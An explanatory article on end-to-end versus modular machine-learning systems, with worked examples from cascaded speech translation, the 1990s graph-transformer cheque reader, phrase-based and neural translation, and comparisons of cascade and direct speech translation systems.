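# End-to-end learning versus modular pipelines

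## What separates a pipeline from an end-to-end system

Many machine-learning systems turn a raw signal into a result, such as a recording into text or a camera image into a steering command. Engineers build them in two broad ways. A pipeline is a chain of stages, each designed or trained for its own job. End-to-end training, also called joint training, adjusts all the learned parts of a system together to reduce the error of its final output. Researchers in document recognition, speech, translation and driving have argued over the choice since the 1990s.

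The older design for translating spoken French into written English is a cascade, the speech field's name for a pipeline whose first stage produces a transcript. A speech recogniser transcribes the French, and a translation model translates the transcript into English. Each is a stage, a part of the system with its own job, input and output. The transcript is the interface, meaning whatever one stage passes to the next. The recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts and the translation model from French sentences paired with English ones, so neither learns from the other's mistakes. Sperber and Paulik (2020), in *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*, trace the design to 1988 and say it was the only feasible one until recently.

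The end-to-end approach is to train one network to turn French audio into English words. Bérard, Pietquin and colleagues (2016), in *Listen and Translate*, built one that used no French text in training or operation. They had no sizeable collection of French recordings with English translations, so they made the audio with a commercial speech synthesiser. Part of the attraction was that the method could work for languages with no written form, which have no transcripts to train on.

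### How an error at the output adjusts the first stage

The cascade can be written as two functions, $y = g(f(x))$. The recogniser $f$ turns the audio $x$ into $z = f(x)$, which crosses the interface to the translator $g$, and $g$ turns $z$ into the translation $y$. The loss $L$ measures how far $y$ is from the correct translation. The recogniser has parameters $a$ and the translator has parameters $b$, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

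For the translator this is simple, because $b$ acts on the output directly. The recogniser acts on the output only through $z$, and the chain rule of calculus supplies the missing link:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial a}$$

The middle factor measures how much the translation changes when the interface value $z$ changes. Separate training never computes it, because the recogniser's own loss compares $z$ with a correct transcript and does not depend on how the translator will use $z$.

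A simple example with single numbers shows the mechanism. Let $f(x) = ax$ and $g(z) = bz$, with $x = 2$, $a = 3$ and $b = 0.5$. Then $z = f(x) = 6$ and $y = g(z) = 3$. If the right answer is 4 and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-4)^2$, the loss is 0.5 and $\partial L/\partial y = -1$. The gradient for $b$ is $-1 \times z = -6$, and for $a$ it is $-1 \times b \times x = -1$. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves $b$ to 0.56 and $a$ to 3.01. The output rises to about 3.37 and the loss falls to about 0.20. The interface value $z$ also rises, from 6 to 6.02, because that brings the output closer to 4, even though nobody supplied a correct value for $z$.

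The same calculation runs backwards through a chain of any length. Each stage uses the gradient at its output to compute the gradients for its parameters and its input. Since that input is the previous stage's output, the calculation can then repeat there. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) sets out this recurrence for whole recognition systems and requires each stage's function to be continuous, and differentiable almost everywhere, with respect to both its parameters and its inputs.

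An ordinary transcript does not meet that condition. The French words *mère* (mother) and *mer* (sea) sound alike. Suppose the recogniser gives *mère* a probability of 0.55 and *mer* 0.45, and the cascade keeps only the likelier word. If a small change in the recogniser's parameters shifts these figures to 0.54 and 0.46, the translator still receives *mère* and outputs "mother". The last factor in the chain rule, $\partial z/\partial a$, is therefore zero, and so is the whole product. If the right translation was "sea", the loss is large but the recogniser learns nothing from it. The derivative does not exist at the point where *mer* overtakes *mère*, because the interface value jumps there.

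One remedy is to pass the probabilities themselves. Bahar, Bieschke and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Integrated End-to-End Training for Cascaded Speech Translation*, trained a recogniser and a translator separately, joined them, and then trained the joined system further on speech paired with translations. In place of a single word, the translator received a distribution over the whole vocabulary, sharpened by an exponent $\gamma$:

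$$p_\gamma(w) = \frac{p(w)^\gamma}{\sum_{w'} p(w')^\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the probabilities pass unchanged. With $\gamma = 2$, the pair 0.55 and 0.45 becomes roughly 0.60 and 0.40, and as $\gamma$ grows, the distribution approaches the old hard choice. For any moderate value, a small change in the recogniser makes a small change in what the translator receives, so the gradient can pass from the translator back to the recogniser.

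Softening an interface can lower translation quality if the next stage wasn't trained on soft input. Before any joint training, Bahar and colleagues fed unsharpened probabilities to a translator trained only on definite words. On an English–German development set, the score fell from 26.2 to 21.9 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Sharpening the probabilities with $\gamma = 1.5$ brought it back to 26.0. The same change made little difference on a set of English audiobooks translated into French, so the size of the effect depends on the data.

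A soft interface can also pass information other than probabilities. *Does Joint Training Really Help Cascaded Speech Translation?* (2022) also describes a design that passes the translator the recogniser's internal vectors for its several best transcripts, bypassing the layer where the translator looks up words.

### Three questions inside one phrase

The label "end-to-end" covers more than this use of the chain rule. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, write that the term "lacks distinction in many ways" and list eight readings of it. One requires a single model without separate acoustic and language models. Another requires training all parameters with one objective. Others rule out starting from models already trained for another purpose, or using outside resources such as pronunciation dictionaries.

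Driving researchers can define "end-to-end" much more broadly. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) counts any system in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions, however many steps its training took. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) uses the phrase for gradient-based training of the whole system, which may well consist of many modules. Engineers using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether a car is end-to-end even if they agree on how it works.

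It helps to ask three things separately:

- Does the architecture have distinct parts, each with an intended job?
- Does training adjust those parts together, for the final output?
- Do the intermediate steps receive labels, that is, correct answers of their own to learn from?

How a system is trained and how it works in use can vary independently. Sperber and Paulik's classification puts conventional cascades and some jointly trained cascades in the same class when in use, since both commit to one intermediate representation and translate from it. Their training differs, and so does what the recogniser passes to the translator. In a conventional cascade it passes a written transcript, while in the jointly trained ones it passes its internal vectors, which let the gradient through.

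Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, held the architecture fixed and varied the labels used in training. Their system takes a small set of images, each showing a line. One network scores each image for whether the line slopes up or down, and another combines the scores to decide whether the number of downward slopes is odd or even. The version they call end-to-end is trained only on the odd-or-even answer, while in the version they call decomposition, the slope network is also trained on the correct slopes.

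A system that translates speech directly, without a separate recogniser, can also use transcripts as training labels. In *Sequence-to-Sequence Models Can Directly Translate Foreign Speech*, Weiss, Chorowski and colleagues (2017) trained such a network to both transcribe and translate, using the same layers to process the audio for both tasks, and its translations improved.

Four kinds of system mark out the space.

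| System | Distinct parts | Trained together | Labels on intermediate steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned chain | Yes | No | Yes, for the stages that learn | Document readers of the kind LeCun and colleagues set out to replace |
| Jointly trained chain | Yes | Yes | No | The line-slope system of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, in its end-to-end version |
| Jointly trained chain with labelled steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | The driving system of *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* |
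| One undivided network | No | Yes, trivially | No | The speech translator of Bérard and colleagues |

Document-reading systems were normally hand-tuned chains of separate stages. One stage found the fields on the page, another cut them into candidate characters, a recogniser scored each candidate, and a last stage picked the best grammatical reading. Engineers trained the recogniser on characters that had already been cut out and labelled. They then assembled the system and adjusted some of its parameters by hand, which LeCun and colleagues thought tedious and "almost certainly suboptimal". Their alternative kept the stages but trained them through one overall loss, and it was used in a commercial cheque reader.

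*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2022) presents a network that still perceives the scene, predicts how other road users will move and then plans a path, with all the steps organised around planning. The training data include correct answers for perception and prediction as well as for driving.

Real systems often fall between rows of the table. The joined translator of Bahar and colleagues learned from transcripts early in training and from translations alone afterwards. Even the undivided network of Bérard and colleagues has an encoder, which processes the audio, and a decoder, which writes the English, but no one specified in advance what information passes between them.

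Whether a module has training labels for its own output is a separate question from whether it is trained jointly with the others. As Glasmachers points out, a designer may intend one module for perception and another for planning, but joint training alone does not force either to do its intended job, or only that job. It can produce any division of labour that lowers the final loss. The name "recogniser" in a diagram is therefore weak evidence that a module still recognises speech after joint training. Training labels for that module's output push it towards its named role, but they do not guarantee that later modules use the output as the diagram suggests.

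### What each side has to show

The case for joint training rests on five premises:

1. A mistake in one stage reaches later stages as fact, which is error propagation.
2. A stage can improve on its own measure while the whole system does not improve, or gets worse. This is objective mismatch.
3. Interfaces that people design throw away useful information. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects: a list of detected vehicles has no place for the reflection.
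4. Labels for intermediate steps are expensive, and joint training can do without them.
5. Enough examples of the complete task exist, or somebody can collect them, for training to find good intermediate representations unaided.

Defenders of separate stages have a list of the same length:

1. When the system fails, engineers can inspect the interfaces and find the stage at fault.
2. Teams can improve or replace one stage while the others go on working.
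3. Each stage can learn from whatever data exist for its own job. Transcribed speech and translated text, for instance, are far more plentiful than translated speech.
4. Correct answers for intermediate steps give training a clearer signal than the final answer alone.
5. Known interfaces and fixed rules make a system's behaviour predictable, at least in the conditions its designers planned for.

Few of these premises favour either approach as a whole. Error propagation is worst when a stage commits to a single answer, and a pipeline can reduce it by passing probabilities between stages. Objective mismatch comes from training the stages separately, so training them jointly would address it. The premise about a clearer training signal supports a jointly trained pipeline with labelled steps at least as strongly as it supports a hand-tuned one. Finding faults requires an interface that people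 can read and that later stages actually use, which dividing a system into stages does not guarantee.

The advantages claimed for each approach have changed little. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) still credits driving pipelines with traceable faults and independently developed modules, and single networks with simplicity and adaptability. It recommends hybrids, but it is a narrative review with no driving experiments of its own, so it is better evidence of the arguments people make than of whether they are correct.

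The dispute took hold in document reading in the 1990s, in speech recognition during the 2010s, and in speech translation from about 2016. In driving, the ALVINN network steered from camera and laser range-finder input as early as 1989, but end-to-end learning became prominent only after the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a much larger network to steer a commercial car in 2016. Neither approach has won in speech translation. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) cites recent evaluation campaigns in which cascades again beat direct models, while in *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) the leader on one test set depends on how translation quality is measured.

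## Bank cheque reading in the 1990s and training through graphs

Banks in the 1990s spent a great deal of time and money verifying the amounts on cheques, so a machine that read only some of them could still save money. Such a machine can reject a cheque when its confidence is low and leave it to a human operator. Its performance is therefore measured by the shares of cheques it reads correctly, misreads and rejects. According to LeCun and colleagues, banks considered a system worthwhile if it read at least 50% of cheques with less than 1% error. Their own system read the amount in numerals and ignored the amount in words.

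The amount on a personal cheque is in a standard place, but the handwriting is hard to read. Business cheques are clearly printed, but their layout varies, so a date, a cheque number or a "not to exceed" limit can be mistaken for the amount. In a hand-tuned chain, the field finder has to choose among these strings before any other stage has read them. Bottou and Le Cun (2005), in *Graph Transformer Networks for Image Recognition*, argue that it is very difficult to locate the amount without noticing that its characters are mostly digits and form a sensible sum, and conclude that "purely sequential approaches do not work."

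Cutting the amount into characters raises the same difficulty, because the best evidence for a cut is that the pieces on either side look like characters. It also makes training the recogniser separately awkward, because the recogniser has to reject badly cut pieces. Somebody has to label examples of these, and the right labels are unclear. LeCun and colleagues ask, for example, whether the right half of a cut-up 4 should count as a 1 or as no character.

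### Passing on scored alternatives

Their solution was to have each stage pass a graph to the next. *Global Training of Document Processing Systems Using Graph Transformer Networks* (Bottou, Bengio and LeCun, 1997) had already presented this design, whose name is unrelated to the transformer networks behind current language models. A graph is a set of points joined by arrows called arcs, with a start and an end. Each arc carries a candidate, such as a piece of the image or a character, and a penalty, which is small when the candidate looks good. Any route from start to end is a complete hypothesis, and its penalty is the sum of the penalties on its arcs.

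Suppose a cheque for 3.45 dollars also bears a date and a printed limit of 10,000 dollars. The reader processes it in five steps:

1. **Field location.** Hand-written image rules pick out rectangular zones that might hold the amount. Each zone becomes one arc, with a penalty based on its position, size and proportions. The amount, the date and the limit all stay in the graph.
2. **Segmentation.** The segmenter uses heuristic oversegmentation: rules propose more cuts than necessary, in the hope that the right ones are among them. One rule drops a line from the top of the image, bends it around any ink it meets, and cuts straight through where it gets stuck. Arcs carry single pieces of ink and groups of neighbouring pieces, so a 4 in two fragments appears both as two candidates and as one.
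3. **Recognition.** LeNet-5, a neural network that applies the same small filters across an image, scores every candidate piece. It replaces each arc with 96 arcs, one for each of 95 printable characters and one for rubbish, and adds its own penalty to the segmenter's.
4. **Grammar.** This step compares the result with a second graph that holds every well-formed amount, and keeps only the routes that appear in both. Routes that spell the date drop out here.
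5. **Selection.** The Viterbi algorithm, an efficient method for finding the best route through a graph, returns the amount with the lowest total penalty.

The system chooses an answer only at the last step, so it can use the character scores and the grammar to choose the field. Delaying the choice helps only if the correct candidate is in the graph. If the segmenter never proposes the right cut, no path through the graph gives the correct amount, and later stages cannot recover it.

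The recogniser assigns penalties rather than probabilities so that it can mark a poor cut by scoring every character badly. If it had to divide a total probability of 1 among the characters for every piece of ink, it would have to treat half a 4 as some character. The system converts scores to probabilities only at the end, over complete readings. Bottou and Le Cun note that Lafferty and colleagues arrived at the same solution in 2001 with conditional random fields, a family of statistical models for labelling sequences.

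### What one training step does

Joint training needs a loss that uses only the correct amount as its label. An obvious choice is the penalty of the best route that spells that amount. The trouble is that the recogniser can lower this loss by giving every character a low penalty whatever the image shows, a failure that LeCun and colleagues call collapse. Their discriminative forward loss prevents it by setting the correct routes against all routes. For a set of routes $S$ with penalties $c_r$, the forward penalty is

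$$F(S) = -\log \sum_{r \in S} e^{-c_r}$$

This is a soft version of the minimum. It lies close to the lowest penalty in the set when one route is much better than the rest, and falls further when several routes are good. That matters because different cuts can lead to the same amount, and each such route is extra evidence for it. The loss is

$$L = F(\text{correct routes}) - F(\text{all routes})$$

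Say that only two routes for the 3.45 cheque have penalties low enough to matter. One spells 3.45 and has a penalty of 1.2. The other spells 8.45 and has a penalty of 0.9, so the machine would give the wrong answer. The routes share every arc except one, where the recogniser gave 3 a penalty of 0.7 and 8 a penalty of 0.4. The forward penalty of the single correct route is just 1.2. For both routes together it is $-\log(e^{-1.2} + e^{-0.9}) \approx 0.35$. The loss is therefore about 0.85, and $e^{-0.85} \approx 0.43$ is the probability that the system assigns to the correct amount. The gradients on the two route penalties follow from that probability:

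$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_{3.45}} = 1 - 0.43 = +0.57 \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c_{8.45}} = -(1 - 0.43) = -0.57$$

If the penalties could be adjusted directly, a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 would lower the correct reading's penalty to 1.14 and raise its rival's to 0.96, cutting the loss to 0.79. After the third step, 3.45 would have the lower penalty. The gradient would still be nonzero at that point, so training would continue to widen the gap.

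In the real system, the network computes the penalties, and the chain rule carries the gradient back to the weights that produced the scores for 3 and 8. The shared arcs receive no gradient because their contributions from the two halves of the loss cancel, so training concentrates on the part of the image that caused the mistake. If the rival route had read half of a 4 as a 1, the same step would have raised the penalty for that reading, even though the fragment had no label.

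This interface passes on the candidates' scores along with the candidates, and the loss varies smoothly with those scores. The gradient can therefore pass back through the interface, which it could not do through the hard choice between *mère* and *mer*.

The same calculation gives the confidence used to decide whether to reject a cheque. The machine's answer of 8.45 has a probability of only 0.57, so a bank that tolerates few errors would set its threshold above that and send the cheque to an operator.

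### The test on handwritten words

The most direct evidence for joint training in this work comes from an experiment on recognizing words written on a pen computer. Bengio, Le Cun and Henderson first reported it in *Globally Trained Handwritten Word Recognizer using Spatial Representation, Convolutional Neural Networks*, and LeCun and colleagues included it in their 1998 paper. The researchers first trained a network on about 100,000 isolated characters. They then used 3,500 lower-case words to train the network jointly with the stage that assembles its outputs into words, so as to reduce errors on whole words. The test set held 881 words by writers who had not contributed to the training data.

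They did this for two designs. One used heuristic oversegmentation, like the cheque reader. The other swept the network across the whole word without a segmenter, and the next stage extracted a sequence of characters from the overlapping outputs.

| Design | Dictionary | Word error before joint training | Word error after | Character error before | Character error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
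| Oversegmentation | 25,461 words | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Oversegmentation | None | 22.5% | 17% | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Segmentation-free | None | 38% | 26% | 12.4% | 8.2% |

Word errors fell by between a quarter and a third in every row. With 881 test words, the improvement in the first row is only about twelve words, which would be weak evidence on its own. The improvements in the other two rows are about 48 and 106 words.

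It is less clear how much of the gain came from the joint loss. The second phase also trained the network on 3,500 words that the first phase had not used. A fair control would have been to cut those words into labelled characters and continue the separate training on them, but neither paper reports one. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from more data, or from data more like the test data.

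Hand-designed knowledge had at least as large an effect as joint training. Before any word-level training, Bengio and colleagues replaced character-by-character size adjustment with a procedure that fits four guide lines to the whole word and straightens it. With the dictionary in use, this cut word errors from 7.3% to 4.6%, a larger relative reduction than joint training then achieved. The dictionary had an even larger effect. The jointly trained oversegmentation system misread 17% of words without it, compared with 4.6% for the separately trained system with it.

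The segmentation-free design gained the most from joint training, but its error rate was still 26%, against 17% for the design with a segmenter. LeCun and colleagues thought it extremely promising but acknowledged that it had not yet produced better results. According to *Understanding LSTM* (2019), recurrent networks, which carry information along a sequence, were applied to handwriting from 2007 with a training method that needs no marked character boundaries. They later outperformed recognisers based on hidden Markov models, an older statistical technique. The lead of the hand-coded segmenter in the 1990s is therefore weak evidence that handwriting recognition needs one.

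### Why the cheque reader improved

LeCun and colleagues tested the cheque reader on 646 business cheques that software had classed as machine-printed. It read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. The previous system had read 68% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 31%. About 90 more of the 646 cheques could therefore bypass a human operator at the same error rate. For a natural mixture of business and personal cheques, *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* reported 50% correct, 1% wrong and 49% rejected, close to the threshold the banks had set.

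NCR built the reader into its cheque-processing machines, and banks began using it in June 1996. Bottou later wrote in *Graph Transducer Networks explained* that such machines had run for more than a decade and processed about one billion cheques a year.

This success is easy to mistake for a success of joint training. The abstract of the 1997 paper by Bottou and colleagues credits the record accuracy to neural recognisers "combined with global training techniques". The fuller account of 1998 gives three main causes for the improvement on business cheques:

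- The recogniser was larger and had learned from more data.
- The new system made much more efficient use of the grammar of cheque amounts.
- The graph design made it easy to test heuristics, adjust parameters and tune the system.

LeCun and colleagues add that "the importance of global training was only minor in this task", because it involved only a small subset of the parameters. They did not measure the three causes separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the 14-point gain.

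Most of the learning took place before the engineers joined the stages. They trained the recogniser first on 500,000 character images, then on pieces that the segmenter had cut from real cheques and people had labelled by hand. They also taught it to reject bad cuts. Joint training needs only the correct amount for each cheque, so in principle it could have spared them the hand labelling.

The field finder and segmenter also had parameters, and gradients could in principle reach them. LeCun and colleagues write that it was "only practical" to carry the gradients down to the segmenter. However, according to Bottou and Le Cun, the engineers of the system that produced the business cheque results copied the settings of both early stages from the previous hand-tuned reader. With only a few thousand whole cheque images available, they jointly adjusted just the last layer of the network and the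 factors that scale the grammar scores, which was "just enough to make the various submodels work smoothly together".

Bottou and Le Cun also defend this order on principle. They argue that learning the whole task directly from pairs of cheque images and amounts leads to problems of impractical size. In their view, training each stage first on detailed labels makes joint training practical by giving it a starting bias, which limits how freely it can fit a small set of examples.

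The cheque reader is therefore good evidence for two advantages of a well-designed pipeline. Stages can pass scored alternatives to one another, and an engineer can replace the recogniser while reusing an old segmenter. The cheque reader offers little evidence that joint training beats separate training. The word experiment offers some, but it tested joint training only as a finishing step for a network that could already read characters. Neither system had to learn characters from whole words or amounts alone.

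Document readers have since moved much more of the work into single networks, though separate stages keep reappearing. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of optical character recognition, notes that engineers can still test and upgrade the parts of a modular pipeline independently, but that a missed region or wrong layout label can cause errors in later steps. *Qianfan-OCR* (2026) describes one network that turns a page image into structured text and can optionally output the page layout first. MinerU2.5, the predecessor of the system in *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026), handles layout analysis and content recognition as separate tasks inside a single 1.2-billion-parameter model.

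## How errors pass between stages, with translation as the test

The usual case for taking error propagation seriously, the problem of later stages receiving a mistake as fact, is a multiplication. Suppose a pipeline has four stages, each right on 95% of inputs. If their errors are independent and any single error ruins the result, the whole system is right on

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

or 81% of inputs. With ten such stages the figure is 60%.

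Both assumptions usually fail. A mumbled word or a rare name is hard for every stage, so the stages tend to fail on the same inputs. If all four stages failed on the same 5% of inputs, the system would still be right on 95%. If their failures never overlapped, it would be right on 80%. Assuming independence gives about 81%, which is close to the worst case.

Many errors also do no harm. A recogniser may write "a" for "the" in a sentence to be translated into Russian, which has no articles. A translator may use context to interpret "see" as "sea" in "the see was calm". If half the mistakes of the first three stages are harmless, each of those stages has an effective failure rate of 2.5%, and the system is right on $0.975^3 \times 0.95 \approx 88\%$ of inputs.

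Multiplying the stages' accuracies can also overestimate the accuracy of the whole pipeline, because engineers often test a stage on clean inputs that differ from what it will receive in use. Sperber and Paulik describe speech recognisers that produce unpunctuated, spoken-style text and translators trained on punctuated, written text. Such a translator can do worse in the pipeline than on its own test even when the recogniser gets every word right.

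The damage an error does depends heavily on the stage that receives it. Many early speech translators relied on parsers that could not handle malformed sentences, so a single misheard word could make the translation fail. Statistical translation models, which came later, were less affected by such errors.

A later stage can also make an error worse. *CVSS Corpus and Massively Multilingual Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2022) gives an example in which a German speaker said that Mogadischu is the capital of Somalia. The first stage of a cascade turned the city's name into the English text "UgoDIShu". The speech synthesiser pronounced this as four words, which a recogniser transcribed as "hugo d i shoo". A direct model, which had no text in between, mostly copied the original pronunciation, and people could understand it. But overall, the direct models in the paper's experiments did not translate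 better than the cascades.

### What a transcript leaves out

A cascade can lose something even when no stage makes a mistake. Let $X$ be the audio, $Z$ the transcript and $Y$ the right translation. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing the audio reduces uncertainty about the translation. Since the recogniser computes $Z$ from $X$ alone, the data-processing inequality applies:

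$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$$

A transcript cannot contain more information about the right translation than the audio did. It contains as much only if the audio adds nothing once the transcript is known. Sperber and Paulik show that a cascade assumes this condition holds.

This fails in one of their examples, where an English speaker asks, "will you have cheese or jam?" With one intonation, cheese and jam are two suggestions among many, and with another they are the only two choices. Japanese uses different wording for each meaning. If both meanings are equally common and the intonation always settles which one the speaker intends, the audio carries one bit that a perfect transcript lacks. A translator that reads only the words will then choose correctly half the time, however good it is.

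The inequality favours direct models in principle, but it doesn't measure how much information a transcript loses, which may be very little, or how easily a model can learn to use the information it receives. A transcript removes the room's echo and the speaker's accent and leaves text, which translation models already handle well. The inequality limits the best possible cascade, but real systems of both kinds usually fall some way short of their limits.

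### Passing on more than one transcript

Defenders of pipelines have a reply that the cheque reader has already illustrated, which is to pass on several scored candidates. Ideally, the translator would consider every possible transcript $z$ and weight it by its probability:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

There are far too many transcripts for that. A simple cascade keeps only the most probable one, whereas an n-best system keeps a ranked list of the top $n$. Consider three French transcripts that sound identical, the last of which contains a common spelling mistake:

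| Transcript | Probability | English |
|---|---|---|
| la mère qu'il a vue | 0.40 | the mother he saw |
| la mer qu'il a vue | 0.35 | the sea he saw |
| la mer qu'il a vu | 0.25 | the sea he saw |

The simple cascade translates the first line of the list and writes "mother". The n-best system adds up the probabilities across the list, gets 0.60 for "sea", and writes "sea". The results differ because the recogniser had split the probability of the right word between two spellings.

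A list of possible transcripts doubles in length with each uncertain word that has two options. Ten such words give 1,024 transcripts, most of them nearly the same. A lattice stores them as a graph, like the one in the cheque reader, and needs only 20 arcs for the uncertain words.

A lattice carries at least as much information about the translation as the single best transcript, because a system can derive that transcript from the lattice. Sperber and Paulik report that translating from lattices helps most when the audio is difficult. This is expected, since the single best transcript is usually right when the audio is clean. An ordinary word lattice still does not record intonation, so it does not help with the cheese and jam example.

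### Text translation before and after 2016

Text translation went from a pipeline to a single network within a few years. Until the mid-2010s, the leading systems were phrase-based, and engineers built them in four steps:

1. An alignment program compared millions of translated sentence pairs and linked each word to its likely counterpart.
2. A second program collected short phrases that agreed with those links into a phrase table, with probabilities based on counts.
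3. A language model learned, from text in the target language alone, which word sequences were fluent.
4. A tuning program set the weights for combining the scores from the earlier steps, usually to maximise BLEU on a small set of sentences.

To translate a sentence $x$, the system searched for the output $y$ with the highest weighted score $\sum_k \lambda_k h_k(x,y)$, where $\lambda_k$ is the weight on score $h_k$. Errors pass between stages during training. A wrong link between two words can put a wrong pair into the phrase table, and tuning, which adjusts perhaps a dozen weights, cannot remove it. A low language model score can still keep the pair out of the translation if the resulting sentence reads badly.

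Researchers showed in 2014 that one neural network could learn the whole task of translation from pairs of sentences, and in 2016 Google began to replace its phrase-based service with such a network. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, asked people to rate translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.89, the new one 5.43 and human translators 5.50. From Chinese to English, the averages were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64. The network closed almost nine-tenths of the gap between the old system and human translators for English to Spanish, and three-fifths for Chinese to English.

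That is a large improvement, but it is hard to say how much of it came from removing the stages, because Google changed both the kind of model and the way it was trained. A neural network generalises across similar words and uses the whole sentence as context, neither of which a phrase table does well.

The new approach also needed a lot of data at first. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds of system to translate English into Spanish on samples of different sizes. With 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based one 16.4. The neural system overtook the phrase-based one at about 24 million words. With the smallest sample, a larger language model raised the phrase-based score to 21.8, which shows how a separate stage can use untranslated text.

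Two years later, Sennrich and Zhang found in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* that careful tuning let neural systems win with far less data. The early figures are therefore a poor guide to how much data a neural translator needs.

### Cascades and direct models trained on the same data

Speech translation offers a cleaner test because both designs can use the same kinds of network and differ mainly in whether they translate from a transcript or directly from the audio. The comparison is fairest when both systems also learn from the same data. Under that condition, sometimes the end-to-end system does better and sometimes the pipeline does.

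*Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) compared a direct model with a cascade of identical architecture. The direct model was also trained on recognition and text translation, using the same transcripts as the cascade. It did better than the cascade when both had the full training data, but worse when both had only part of it. A likely reason is that mapping sound directly to foreign text is more complicated to learn.

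A test on subtitles favoured the direct design more clearly. In *Direct Speech Translation for Automatic Subtitling* (2022), the direct model scored 3.9 BLEU higher on average than a cascade trained on the same data. The cascade divided the speech into caption blocks, then translated them one at a time. A badly placed boundary could separate a word from the context needed to translate it, so errors could pass between stages even when every word was recognised correctly. The cascade might have avoided some of these errors by translating longer passages.

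A cascade can also beat an end-to-end system on equal data if its stages are trained to work together. Lam, Schamoni and Riezler (2020), in *Cascaded Models With Cyclic Feedback For Direct Speech Translation*, used the translator's results to choose which transcripts the recogniser should learn from. They also trained the translator on several transcripts of each recording, so that it became more tolerant of odd spellings. This cascade beat an end-to-end system with identical components and the same data by up to 3.8 BLEU on one German–English collection and up to 5.1 on another.

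Differences of this size may matter less to readers than to researchers. In *Cascade versus Direct Speech Translation*, Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2021) had professional translators correct the output of one strong cascade system and one strong direct system, which translated English speech into German, Italian and Spanish. They concluded that the gap between the two had closed. The systems made slightly different mistakes, but people could not tell them apart by those mistakes and preferred neither. *Towards Building Large Scale Datasets and State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Translation Systems* (2024), which covered 14 Indian languages, likewise found that the two designs performed similarly in most cases.

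### Competitions with unrestricted data

Cascades have done better in the annual campaigns of the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT), where many entrants can use whatever data and models they like. According to *Long-form Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2023), the 2022 and 2023 findings showed cascades ahead in offline translation, where the system has the whole recording before it starts. The two designs were about equal in simultaneous translation, where a cascade may lose time while one stage waits for the other. By 2024, every entry in the offline task was a cascade.

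*Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign* (Abdulmumin, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 32 teams took part across seven areas. Cascades came first in simultaneous translation that year, which is one reason the system in *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) is also a cascade. Its designers also wanted to choose each part separately, and hoped to learn which parts would suit a later joint model.

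Entrants have found ways to limit error propagation. *KIT's Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025* (Koneru, Züfle and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with an added final stage that revises the translation using the whole document as context. The cascade in *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) transcribes the most recent speech again each time new audio arrives, so it can correct earlier transcription errors.

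The number of cascades entered is weaker evidence than their scores, because cascades are convenient as well as strong. Teams can build them from models that others have already trained.

How two systems compare can also depend on the measure. Luu and Bojar (2025), in *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation*, connected a speech encoder to a large language model and trained the combined system on about 400 hours of English TED talks with German translations. They compared it with an off-the-shelf cascade that used Whisper for recognition and NLLB for translation. The table includes COMET, a learned measure that predicts how people would rate a translation.

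| Test set | BLEU, joint model | BLEU, cascade | COMET, joint model | COMET, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 41.3 | 39.8 | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| IWSLT 2021 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 70.5 | 64.5 |
| IWSLT 2022 | 39.6 | 41.9 | 70.3 | 65.3 |

The joint model had an advantage on the TED talks because it had trained on similar material. On the other two sets, one system scores higher on BLEU and the other on COMET. The joint model's own transcripts of the 2022 set had 22.6% word errors, against 11.8% for Whisper's. If COMET's ranking is correct for that set, the joint model translated better despite transcribing much worse, so word errors in a transcript are a poor predictor of translation quality when comparing systems of different designs.

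Systems that produce speech raise the same problem. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* reports that Qwen3-Omni, a joint model, had the best text quality, but a two-stage cascade scored highest when a speech recogniser transcribed the spoken output for scoring. The first stage of that cascade is also a joint model, which turns foreign speech directly into translated text. The end-to-end systems sounded more natural when speaking languages other than English.

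### Why cascades stayed competitive

The main reason is that translated speech is scarce, whereas the stages of a cascade can be trained on much larger and more varied collections of transcribed speech and translated text. One of the encoders Luu and Bojar used had already been trained on 60,000 hours of audio, 150 times as much as the translated speech available to them for a well-resourced language pair.

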